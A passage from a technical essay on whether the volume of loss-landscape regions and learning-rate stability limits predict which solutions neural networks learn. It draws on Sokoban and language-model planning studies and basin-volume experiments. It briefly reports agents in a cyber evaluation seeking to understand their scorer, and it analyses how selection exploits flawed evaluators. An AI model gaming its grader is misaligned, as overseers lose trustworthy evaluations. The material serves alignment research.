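Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, predicted how boxes would move up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They distinguished a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several plans, evaluates them and selects the one with the highest value. They were confident that the network had a plan, but concluded with low confidence that it didn't search.

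*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping group, analyzed much more of the network and reached a different conclusion. It reports that the network stores a strength for pushing a box in each direction from each square. Fixed patterns of weights extend promising paths one square at a time. When a path runs into a wall, negative values travel back along it and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both paths stayed active.

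Taufeeque and colleagues call this agent a mesa-optimizer. It generates options, compares them and picks one, so I think it counts as learned search, though a crude kind. The path strengths act somewhat like an internal objective, but unlike the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step, they take no account of length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because shorter paths tend to connect first, and Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it take the longer one.

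Two of their other results matter more for the volume argument than what to call the agent. They found the same main components in four more networks trained from different random seeds, so ordinary training doesn't need a lucky start to reach them. They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which kept longer paths stable, and the agent then solved a 40 × 40 level despite having trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Because they chose this change deliberately, it doesn't measure the width of the basin, and a random change of the same size might have made the agent fail. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that long plans need finely tuned weights.

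### How far ahead language models plan

A critic could still argue that learned search outside board games is shallow, consisting of heuristics with a little look-ahead. Research on language models partly supports this.

Reading a future word from a model's internal values doesn't prove that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that one could predict the later outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 even if it did no planning. To call something planning, they require an internal representation that causes the later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes plans that a probe can detect from plans that patching shows to affect the output.

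Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models, a family of openly available language models, with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", a model must already represent "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model was the smallest that did this reliably. Switching off its "accountant" features made it worse at choosing "an", and amplifying the corresponding features in weaker models made them better at it. This requires planning only one word ahead. In rhyming couplets, the models often represented a rhyming word early, but there was little sign that they built the line towards it. Lindsey and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku did build lines towards a planned rhyme, so some models have this ability.

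In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps ahead a model can plan without writing out intermediate steps. They used a graph in which several paths of equal length lead out from a central node. Given the node at the end of one path, the model had to name the first node on the way to it. A small transformer learned to do this when it took up to three planning steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4, with only examples in its prompt, reached seven. Newer models may do better, but the progress is small for such a large increase in scale.

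One of their results supports the claim that training misses some good solutions. Models trained on six-step problems never did better than guessing, even though models trained on five-step problems could solve problems with up to eight steps. The networks could therefore represent a strategy for six steps, but gradient training on six-step problems didn't find it when only a completely correct answer earned credit.

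The limit disappeared when the models could write out their reasoning, and they learned to solve 20-step problems, the longest in the study, in only 20 training updates. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) likewise found that when models reason step by step, their hidden states mostly support the next local step rather than a plan for the whole answer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded an agent's next action from its activations with 66.49% accuracy after the agent had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before. For sequences of five or more actions, decoding worked better from the activations before the reasoning, which suggests that the agent had a rough longer plan from the start.

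The reply about shallowness is therefore fairly strong for a single pass through a language model, but much weaker for a model that reasons in text. Such a model can write down an option, criticise it and try another, so each pass only has to perform a small step. The reasoning is at least readable, though it might justify a choice the model has already made. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) investigates this possibility for decisions to use a tool.

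Shallow search can also produce extreme outcomes. In the toy model, comparing 1,000 options gives 3.2 standard deviations, compared with 4.9 for a million. A crude heuristic scorer may make the outcomes worse, because it makes more mistakes that the search can find.

### How far selection moves a model's output

Another reply puts a number on how far selection can move a model from its usual behaviour. Suppose someone draws $N$ outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Rank all possible outputs by score, so that the rank $u$ of a random output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $N$ has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and its KL divergence from the model's ordinary output is

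$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du \;=\; \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula gives 1.4 nats for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 12.8 for a million. If some outputs tie, the divergence is smaller, so the formula is an upper bound. The bound grows only logarithmically with $N$, so even heavy selection seems to leave the model fairly close to where it started.

Choosing the best of $N$ draws gives real protection against rare outputs, because an output with probability $p$ in one draw is chosen with probability at most $Np$. If the model would propose molecular smiley faces once in $10^{12}$ attempts, choosing the best of a million raises the chance to at most one in a million.

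But a change with a low KL divergence can still be harmful, and 12.8 nats is enough to make a bad plan likely if the plan is only moderately rare. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance per draw has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million draws, and if the scorer rates it highest, the search picks it whenever it appears.

The bound also assumes that the search picks among complete, independent outputs from a fixed model. A search that builds its plan in stages can move the output much further while scoring the same number of options. If it chooses the best of 10 options at each of 20 steps, it can move the output by up to 28 nats after scoring only 200 options. A search over complete plans would have to score about 4 trillion of them to move it as far. The Sokoban agent builds its plans in roughly this staged way. Training can also shift the starting point. In Leela, the network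 learns to imitate the results of its own tree search, and the next round of search starts from the updated network.

### Agents that don't seek the highest evaluation

Alex Turner objects to the assumption that a capable agent looks for the plan it evaluates most highly. He argues that an agent can use evaluations to make decisions without having high evaluations as its goal. For example, a woman who wants her friends to enjoy an evening thinks of a few things they might do and picks one that sounds good. She doesn't search every conceivable evening for the one she would rate highest. Doing so would be foolish, because the plan she rated highest might well be one that fooled her. Turner thinks training could produce agents that care about things in this ordinary way.

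In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope gives a compatible account of how preferences form. People eat ice cream, it triggers a reward in the brain, and they become more inclined to seek it out. This process doesn't require them to search for whatever would trigger the most reward. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AIs for bad actions, which he admits isn't easy when nobody knows the exact shape of a learned reward function.

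The game-playing networks show that Turner's kind of agent is at least possible. Leela's network drops moves that score better on its own estimate of who will win, and the Sokoban agent follows whichever path connects first. Neither consistently takes the option that an internal evaluation would rank highest. But these networks are too simple to show what a more general agent would care about, and trained agents do sometimes take an interest in how people grade them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cyber evaluation seemed driven mainly by wanting to understand how its scorer worked.

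An agent with good motives can still overrate the plan it picks, and the expected error grows with the number of plans it compares. Suppose an agent cares about the real quality of its plans, but its evaluations have a correlation of only 0.5 with that quality. If it picks the plan it rates highest out of 10, that plan will on average be 0.8 standard deviations less good than it looks. If it picks from a million, the average gap is 2.4 standard deviations. An agent that understood this could stop searching early or distrust results that looked too good. Turner is probably right that a sensible agent would do so, but training may reward longer searches for as long as they keep improving the score.

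His argument also covers only the agent's own motives. If developers take many proposals from a well-meaning agent and choose the one that a separate classifier rates highest, as in Belrose and Pope's hospital example, the classifier's mistakes determine which one they run.

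## Does volume predict which solution training finds?

The volume argument could still be right about where a network's weights end up, whatever plans the trained network chooses. Its first premise is that among solutions with similar loss, training finds each kind roughly in proportion to its volume. Some researchers test this by comparing the size of the low-loss region around a trained network with that of the region around a network that training would normally miss. Others draw weights at random until a network fits the training data, then check whether it does as well on new data as a trained one.

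### Measuring a region in many dimensions

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, used a method that later studies have built on. They started at a trained network, picked a random direction in parameter space and moved in a straight line until the loss passed a cutoff of 0.1. They recorded the distance $r$ and repeated this for 3,000 directions. In $n$ dimensions the volume is

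$$V = \omega_n \times \text{average of } r^n$$

where $\omega_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In two dimensions this is just $\pi r^2$, averaged over directions.

The method counts only points that a straight line from the original network can reach without leaving the region. Scherlis and Belrose also use straight lines, but they stop when the network's predictions differ from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, so the networks in their region make similar predictions as well as having similar scores.

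Raising $r$ to the power $n$ is a problem because it magnifies small differences in distance. With a million weights, a direction in which the region extends 0.1% further adds about $10^{434}$ times as much to the average. The estimate is therefore approximately the longest measured distance raised to the millionth power, divided by the number of directions measured.

Even that longest distance is usually much too short. Take an ellipsoid with a million axes, half of them with a half-width of 1 and half with a half-width of 10. Its volume depends on the geometric mean of the half-widths, which is about 3.16. But a random direction points slightly along every axis, so the narrow axes limit the distance to the boundary to about 1.41. The volume calculated from a typical direction is therefore too small by a factor of about $10^{351{,}600}$.

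More sampling hardly helps, because the results from different directions vary by only a few hundred orders of magnitude. The average over all possible directions would be correct, but only because of directions that lie almost entirely along the long axes, and these are too rare for random sampling ever to find.

Scherlis and Belrose therefore choose directions that favour the flatter weights, then correct their estimates for this bias. They roughly identify the flatter weights from the running average of squared gradients that the optimiser Adam already keeps. This raised their volume estimates by more than extra random directions plausibly could have. A higher estimate is almost certainly better, because the chance of overestimating the true volume by $m$ orders of magnitude is at most $10^{-m}$.

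This method gave an estimate of one chance in $10^{3.6 \times 10^8}$ for Pythia 31M, about the same as correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The figure depends heavily on the cutoff. The measured volume changed with the cutoff roughly as it would in a quadratic bowl, and if that continues, tightening the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.0001 nats would add about 31 million to the exponent.

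The estimated volume also fell throughout Pythia's training, sharply at first and then more smoothly. Training evidently moves into smaller and smaller regions as long as this lowers the loss. Premise 1 is only about which of several equally good regions training ends up in.

### Networks trained to fail

To find solutions that training normally misses, Huang and colleagues changed the loss. They took the usual loss on the training set and added a term that rewards wrong answers on other examples from the same source:

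$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{right answers, training set}} + \beta\,L_{\text{wrong answers, other examples}}$$

They call this poisoning, and $\beta$ is the poisoned share of each batch. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, a normally trained network got 97.1% of test images right and a poisoned one got 28.2%, although both got every training image right. The basins around good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those around bad minima.

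A small difference in radius can produce that gap. In a network with about 270,000 weights, a 9% difference is enough to produce a gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude. Huang and colleagues give that size for a network of the same type that they trained on other images.

The swiss roll, a toy problem in which two classes of points wind around each other, shows why the poisoned regions were small. The normal network's boundary lay well away from the training points, so it could shift a little without misclassifying any. The poisoned network left many training points on small islands of the right class, or at the tips of narrow peninsulas, where a slight change in the weights would put them on the wrong side.

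Huang and colleagues then designed a problem to make the sensible solution sharp. The network had to separate rings of red and blue points. When the gap between the inner rings was wide, it consistently learned a circular boundary. When they narrowed the gap, a circle had to pass very close to the points on both sides, and the two networks they show instead picked out some of the red points and kept well away from the more numerous blue ones. This is good evidence for the volume argument, though from only two networks, because changing the width of the simple, intended solution changed whether training found it.

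Scherlis and Belrose repeated the poisoning experiment on an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. As they expected, the poisoned network ended with a smaller volume than the normal one, but its volume was larger for much of training. It fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on ordinary held-out images and on the poison images diverged sharply. Their explanation is that at first the poison only slows learning, and a network that has learned less has a larger volume. A large volume can therefore mean that a network is simple and good or that it hasn't learned much yet.

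They could also tell the two finished networks apart using clean training images, on which both behaved the same. This is encouraging for detecting hidden behaviour from volume, although the poison here had forced the network to store many exceptions.

Both studies measured the region around one network at a time. On the swiss roll, Huang and colleagues found bad minima close to every point they tried along SGD's path, and many such regions could have a large total volume even if each is small. Drawing weights at random avoids this problem because it samples from all the regions.

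### Guessing until a network fits

Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested a procedure called guess-and-check, which draws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. This procedure can favour one kind of solution over another only by its volume. With small training sets, the resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by SGD, and so did networks found by a search method that adjusts the weights without using gradients. If this held generally, gradient descent would be little more than a fast way to draw a random network that fits the training data.

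Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found a flaw in it. With each method, they collected 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell the digit 0 from the digit 7, using 16 training images. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%.

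But weights that large produce very large outputs. Once such a network classifies the training images correctly, its loss and gradient are close to zero, so SGD nearly stops while the boundary is still close to those images. With a standard initialization, which scales the weights to suit the size of each layer, SGD's average accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess-and-check didn't improve, because shrinking all the weights in a layer of a ReLU network scales its outputs without changing which one is largest. The guess-and-check networks therefore made four to five times as many errors as the networks SGD trained from the standard initialization.

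SGD keeps lowering the loss after it has fitted every training image, but its lower loss does not fully explain why its networks do better than the random ones on new images. Peleg and Hein looked at SGD after a single pass through the data, when its losses (adjusted for the scale of the outputs) covered about the same range as those of the random networks. SGD still did better at matched loss. They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted the training images perfectly, and it improved almost all of them on new images.

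They conclude that solutions that generalize well fill only a small part of the volume that fits the data, and that SGD itself is biased toward them. On this task, the work is better evidence against the volume hypothesis than for it, although Fan and colleagues cite it as confirmation.

The architecture does have some influence. Adding layers made the random networks worse and either hurt SGD or left it about the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. Widening the networks improved SGD but made little difference to guess-and-check.

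Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, divided into two classes, and guess-and-check can't handle many more. A function that assigns the classes by coin flips gets all 32 right about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and each extra example doubles the expected number of attempts.

Studies that estimate volume by methods other than random guessing have been more favourable to the volume hypothesis. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reports that, when a small network classified points on spirals, the settings that fit the training data and took up the most volume had very high test accuracy. Deeper networks did better. Yang and co-authors (2026) used techniques from molecular dynamics to study larger training sets. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang's team found that in many tasks most of the volume at low training loss had test results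 as good as those of carefully tuned SGD, or better. In one of the team's examples, the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

### Counting networks by their accuracy

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data, so they tested amounts in between, using 30, 300 and 600 training images from ten classes. They estimated a density of states, which in physics is the number of possible arrangements of a system at each energy. Here $g(A, Q)$ is the number of weight settings that give training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. To make the settings countable, they allowed each weight to be only −1 or 1. Their base network has 75,958 weights, so it has $2^{75{,}958}$ possible settings.

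Nobody can check that many, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates $g$ during a random walk:

1. Begin with the same estimate of $g$ for every combination of accuracies.
2. Propose flipping a few weights, typically between three and nine, and work out the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min\left(1,\; g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\right)$, using the current estimates.
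4. Multiply the estimate for wherever the walk now stands by a factor $f$, which starts at about 2.718.
5. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace $f$ with its square root and continue.

Common combinations soon get high estimates, so the walk becomes less likely to return to them and more likely to visit rare ones. When $f$ is very close to 1, the estimates show how many settings each combination has relative to the others. To save time, Pakman and colleagues covered only a limited range of accuracies and divided it among several walks, which sometimes swapped networks. The longest run still took 645 hours.

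For the networks that fit every training image, $g$ has a sharp peak at one test accuracy. A random draw would almost certainly land near that peak, so its position shows how well guess-and-check would do if anyone could wait for it. Pakman and colleagues compared it with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training images at every step. These are the results for the base network on MNIST:

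| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

They made 12 such comparisons, using three architectures, two sets of images, and either full-batch gradient descent or SGD. In all 12, the gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30, but in four it grew between 300 and 600. The largest increase was in a deeper network on MNIST, where full-batch gradient descent led by 8.3 points at 300 images and 12.6 at 600. Results varied by several points between training runs in many of these cases, so some of the increases may be noise.

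A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. In the table, random sampling makes about 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent at 30 images and about 2.2 times as many at 600, so by this measure gradient descent's advantage grows. For the same network on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothes instead of digits, the ratio falls from about 1.7 to 1.4. Pakman and colleagues' explanation for the conflicting studies is plausible, but these results don't show that the advantage would vanish with more data.

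The noise from small batches doesn't explain the advantage either. Full-batch gradient descent has no such noise, and it beat SGD in 16 of the 18 combinations of network, dataset and training size.

The restriction to binary weights is more serious. A weight that can only be −1 or 1 can't change by a small amount, so these networks have no flat or sharp directions in the usual sense, and training them with gradients requires a special method. Pakman and colleagues say they wanted to isolate geometric effects that are otherwise hard to observe, not to model large-scale training.

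Theory does suggest that random networks with ordinary, continuous weights generalize once there is enough data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a small ReLU network of width $w$ and depth $d$ that computes the true function, or nearly so. They then draw a larger network of width $W$ and depth $D$ at random from all those that fit $n$ examples. Apart from constants and logarithms, the chance that it is wrong on a new example is at most about

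$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

The small network fits inside the larger one in an enormous number of ways, because many of the remaining weights can vary without changing the result much. Its function therefore has a large volume. For $w = 10$, $d = 3$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the numerator is 300,000, while the larger network has about 9 million weights. The bound guarantees nothing until $n$ is well above 300,000, so random networks could still do poorly at 16 or 600 examples without contradicting it.

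The theorem applies to randomly drawn networks and doesn't establish how closely SGD resembles random drawing. Its result also depends only on where the labels come from. If the labels came from a flawed smile counter that a small network could compute, a random network that fitted enough of them would learn the flawed counter.

### Better solutions that training misses

Fan and colleagues' needles in a haystack are perhaps the clearest case in which volume predicts what training fails to find. A network trained on 60 MNIST images classified 67.5% of new digits correctly. The weights learned from all 60,000 images fit those 60 images too, and they classify 97.7% of new digits correctly. But this full-data minimum had a smaller basin in the loss for the 60 images, since random changes could not move the weights as far from it as from the small-data minimum before the loss passed a cutoff.

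The small-data minimum loses this advantage as the dataset grows, because it fits new images badly and its loss soon exceeds the cutoff. The minima that training finds also get smaller with more data. The longest distance Fan and colleagues could move from them was roughly proportional to $D^{-0.18}$, where $D$ is here the number of training images. A thousand times as much data therefore divides this distance by about 3.6, which reduces the volume by about 129,000 orders of magnitude in a network with 235,000 weights. The exponent changed to −0.26 with a stricter cutoff and to −0.09 in a convolutional network.

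Fan and colleagues found the same ordering of volumes on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, but not on the swiss roll or in modular arithmetic, where a network calculates remainders after division by 97. On these two problems, minima found with larger training sets sometimes had less volume than those found with even more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that the smaller minima may be so numerous that their combined volume is larger. They also note that the differences were no bigger than the variation between random seeds. Both points are reasonable, but their method measures one region at a time, so it can't test the first. The volume hypothesis would be very hard to refute if its defenders could appeal to unmeasured regions whenever the measured volumes contradicted it.

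Another result from modular arithmetic complicates the volume hypothesis. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 passes through the data to 5,000, the training loss barely changed but test accuracy rose dramatically, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Meanwhile the volume shrank steadily, so training moved from a larger region to a smaller one that fitted the training data about equally well. Fan and colleagues consider this consistent with the volume hypothesis because training found the larger region first. On that reading, volume predicts where training goes early on but not where it ends. The optimiser, AdamW, shrinks the weights slightly at every step, which may have contributed to the move.

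In all of these experiments, the competing solutions fit the same training data about equally well. Huang and colleagues' normal and poisoned networks got every training image right, guess-and-check rejects any network that doesn't, and Fan and colleagues compared minima whose loss was below a common cutoff. An extreme optimum that scored higher in training than the intended solution would not be tied with it in this way. The poisoned regions were also not inherently hard to reach, since gradient descent found them easily once the loss rewarded wrong answers.

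## Does the learning rate keep training out of sharp minima?

Volume aside, gradient descent can miss a narrow minimum because its steps may be too long for it to settle there. Engineers set the step length through the learning rate, so they can raise or lower the limit on how sharp a minimum training can settle in, sometimes without meaning to.

### The stability limit

Take a single weight at distance $x$ from a minimum where the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$. The gradient is $hx$, so one step of gradient descent gives

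$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta h x = (1-\eta h)\,x$$

The distance shrinks only if $1-\eta h$ lies between −1 and 1, which requires

$$h < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

The curvature $2/\eta$ is the *stability limit*. At a learning rate of 0.01, it is 200. If the curvature is 150, the multiplier is −0.5, so each step moves the weight to the other side of the minimum and halves its distance from it. If the curvature is 300, the multiplier is −2 and each step doubles the distance. Even at a curvature of 202, the distance grows by 2% per step, which takes it from a millionth to 1 in about 700 steps.

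At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ the limit is 2,000,000. Most training schedules lower the learning rate over time, and some bring it to zero. As the rate approaches zero, the limit grows without bound, so a minimum of any finite curvature eventually becomes stable, though training still has to reach it.

### Why this isn't a filter on volume

With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Cong and colleagues, 2025) states that, for a quadratic loss, gradient descent lowers the loss at every step only if no eigenvalue exceeds $2/\eta$. If even one eigenvalue is above this limit, training moves away from the minimum.

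Volume depends on the product of the widths in all directions, so the two criteria can give very different results. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and two minima each have a million directions. The first minimum has a curvature of 300 in one direction and 1 in all the others. The second has a curvature of 199 in every direction. Gradient descent can settle only at the second, although the first has about $10^{1{,}149{,}000}$ times the volume.

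The limit implies a minimum width. In a quadratic basin with every curvature below $2/\eta$, the weights can move at least $\sqrt{e\eta}$ in any direction before the loss rises by $e$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $e = 0.01$, that distance is 0.01. The learning rate therefore rules out basins that are narrower than this in even one direction, but it doesn't make training more likely to end in the larger of the remaining basins.

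The limit also applies to a setting of the weights rather than to the function they compute, so training can still reach the same function with different weights. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, studied networks with two weights whose loss depends only on the product of the weights, and started gradient descent right beside a minimum slightly sharper than $2/\eta$. The weights first moved away from the minimum, and then the product oscillated around its best value while the weights slowly became more balanced. Training ended at a minimum with the same product and a sharpness just under $2/\eta$. Gan proves this for a class of losses that includes binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no classification.

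The limit excludes a function altogether only if the function's lowest possible sharpness is above the limit. For a two-weight network that multiplies its input by 150, the lowest possible sharpness is 300, which is too high for a learning rate of 0.01 but not for 0.001. To keep training away from an extreme optimum, the learning rate would have to stay high enough until the end of training.

### Training moves up to the limit

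Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that training usually reaches the limit. When they trained networks by full-batch gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$ and then hovered there. They called the rise *progressive sharpening*. While sharpness hovered, the loss jumped up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. This regime is called the *edge of stability*. The finding fits poorly with the idea that gradient descent moves toward flat regions, because here it moved into sharper ones until the learning rate stopped it.

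Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks at a learning rate of 0.01 until its sharpness reached 200, the limit at that rate. Then they split each run into two copies. One continued at the same learning rate, and its sharpness stayed at the limit. The other continued at half the learning rate, which raised the limit to 400, and its sharpness climbed to the new limit. Since the two copies were identical up to the split, this is good evidence that the learning rate had been holding the sharpness down.

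Above the limit, a quadratic loss would send the weights off to infinity. Real networks avoid this because their curvature changes from place to place. Damian and colleagues (2023) called the mechanism *self-stabilization*. Suppose the weights swing a distance $a$ to either side along the sharpest direction. Averaged over the swing, the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla L + \frac{a^2}{2}\,\nabla\lambda$$

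where $\lambda$ is the sharpness. The second term makes each step go slightly downhill in sharpness as well as in loss. As the swing widens, this term grows until it brings the sharpness back below the limit. The swing then dies down and progressive sharpening resumes. Over many cycles, the extra drift on average cancels the increase in sharpness that ordinary descent would cause.

This explains why training stays near the limit once it gets there. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, wanted to explain why it gets there at all, from starting points that may be far away. A step of length $d$ changes the loss by $-d^2/\eta + \tfrac{1}{2}rd^2$, where $r$ is a weighted average of the curvature along the step. Adding up all the steps gives

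$$\text{average curvature along the steps} = \frac{2}{\eta} - \frac{2 \times \text{total fall in loss}}{\text{sum of } d^2}$$

with longer steps counting for more in the average. The loss can only fall so far. If the weights keep moving, the sum of squared step lengths keeps growing, the last term shrinks towards zero and the average curvature has to approach $2/\eta$.

The proof depends on the weights continuing to move. In a quadratic bowl with a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent moves smoothly to the bottom and stops. The last term then comes to 199, and the average curvature is 200 − 199 = 1, which matches the bowl's. Litman's formula therefore applies to any run, but a run has to reach the edge only if it doesn't converge smoothly first. The formula also doesn't identify which features of neural networks prevent smooth convergence.

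Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers, at learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to 1. The final sharpness was inversely proportional to the learning rate only at the high end of this range. At lower rates, it depended on the architecture and hardly at all on the optimizer, once they had adjusted for how much each optimizer scales up its steps. At the lowest rates, sharpness was lower at the end of training than at the start.

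So the limit has no effect on a run that never reaches it. But every run in this experiment stopped after 200,000 steps, when those at the lowest learning rates had barely reduced their loss. Some of them might have reached the edge with more steps.

### A leaky limit

Measured sharpness can also stay well above the limit. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a small network on all its data at once with 13 optimizers and divided the sharpness by the limit theory predicts for each optimizer. Plain gradient descent had a median ratio of 0.90 at the lowest of five learning rates and 1.62 at the highest. AdaGrad, which adapts the step size for each weight, reached 21. Adam and AdamW stayed just under 1.

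Their explanation is that the theoretical limit assumes every step points in the sharpest direction, whereas real steps combine many directions, most of them less sharply curved. When Lee and Lee measured the curvature along the steps each optimizer took, the median stayed near or below the limit in every case. A minimum with one very sharp direction may therefore be easier to stay near than the quadratic calculation suggests, as long as the steps point mostly in other directions.

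Kwag and colleagues' experiment also gives some evidence that a cap on sharpness doesn't keep networks from learning strange exceptions. They had put 50 mislabelled images among the 10,000 in the training set. After adjusting for step size, the copies that stayed at the edge reduced their loss on these images faster than the copies with half the learning rate. They also learned faster on images altered to lie far from the rest of their class, but more slowly on typical and ambiguous images.

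The swings at the edge of stability follow the sharpest direction, so they help most with examples whose gradients lie in that direction. After a switch to cross-entropy, the altered images lost this advantage because the network soon classified them confidently and their gradients almost vanished, but the mislabelled images kept it. In this case, a tighter limit on sharpness made the network memorize wrong labels faster. The effect weakened with more classes, so it may not matter much in large models.

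### Small batches and momentum

Most training uses small batches, and each batch has its own loss surface. Suppose there are ten training examples, each with a loss that has a curvature of 100 in its own direction and none in the other nine. The average loss has a curvature of only 10 in each direction, so full-batch gradient descent is stable at any learning rate below 0.2. With batches of one example, each step follows a loss with a curvature of 100 in one direction. At a learning rate of 0.03, a step multiplies the distance from the minimum along any given direction by −2 one time in ten and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so the average squared distance grows by 30% per step.

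*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) tracks *batch sharpness*, which is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. Andreyev and Beneventano found in 2024 that under plain SGD this quantity rises to $2/\eta$ and stays there, while the sharpness of the full loss can level off far below that value. Small batches therefore keep training in flatter regions than the full-batch limit would require.

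Momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous update to each new one, and its effect depends on the batch size. With full batches, the gradient along a direction whose curvature is at the limit changes sign at every step. The accumulated update is then $1 - \beta + \beta^2 - \dots = 1/(1+\beta)$ times the latest gradient, so the steps are effectively shorter and the limit rises to $2(1+\beta)/\eta$. With very small batches, random noise dominates the gradients, and they don't consistently alternate in sign. Momentum then raises the effective learning rate to $\eta/(1-\beta)$, which lowers the limit to $2(1-\beta)/\eta$.

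These are the levels at which batch sharpness should settle for a learning rate of 0.01 and a typical $\beta$ of 0.9:

| Method | Very small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| SGD without momentum | 200 | 200 |
| SGD with ordinary momentum | 20 | 380 |
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 20 | 136 |

(Nesterov momentum computes the gradient at the point where the current momentum is about to carry the weights.)

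Andreyev and colleagues found levels close to these formulas in small networks trained on 8,000 images from CIFAR-10, where "very small" meant 16 images or fewer. Between the two extremes, the level rose steadily with batch size. They also restarted training from saved checkpoints with a slightly higher learning rate, a smaller batch or, for small batches, more momentum. When a change pushed batch sharpness above its usual level, the loss spiked and training then settled near the new, lower level, which suggests the plateau was not a coincidence.

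The paper does not prove that training with momentum must become unstable when batch sharpness passes these levels, and all the experiments used squared error on simple image tasks. Still, the 19-fold difference between small and large batches suggests that a developer who increases the batch size could let training enter much sharper regions.

Developers can also lower the limit deliberately. Ghosh and colleagues analysed a training method that adds random noise to the weights before computing each gradient, then averages the gradients over a few noise samples. On a quadratic loss, more noise and fewer samples both lower the limit. In tests on CIFAR-10 with three architectures, the method ended with lower sharpness and higher test accuracy than ordinary gradient descent. However, it would help guard against extreme optima only if those optima are sharp.

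### Adam's limit

Adam and AdamW, the usual optimizers for language models, divide each weight's step by the typical recent size of its gradient. This changes which curvature matters. Instead of the Hessian $H$, one has to use the preconditioned Hessian $P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}$, where $P$ holds those typical gradient sizes. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive the limit for AdamW on a quadratic loss:

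$$\left(\frac{2}{\eta}-\gamma\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step, and $\beta_1$ is Adam's momentum setting. Weight decay barely changes the limit at ordinary settings. At the usual $\beta_1$ of 0.9, the second factor is 19, so the limit is about $38/\eta$, or about 127,000 for a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$.

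This number is on a different scale from the 200 of the earlier example, so it is not necessarily a looser limit. If a weight's gradients are typically about $10^{-5}$ in size, a preconditioned curvature of 127,000 corresponds to an ordinary curvature of only 1.27. If they are about $10^{-3}$, it corresponds to 127. Steep directions tend to have larger gradients, so Adam takes shorter steps there and can stay stable at higher curvature than it could elsewhere. A minimum that is too sharp for SGD may therefore be stable under Adam, and the reverse can happen where gradients are very small.

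### What the noise in SGD prefers

Training can't settle in minima sharper than the stability limit, but many minima usually remain below it. Xu and colleagues show that the noise in SGD steers training towards the flattest of these only in a special case, although people often assume it does so in general.

They start from an existing result about SGD with a small learning rate. It approximately minimizes

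$$L + \frac{\eta}{4}\times \text{average of } \|g_B\|^2$$

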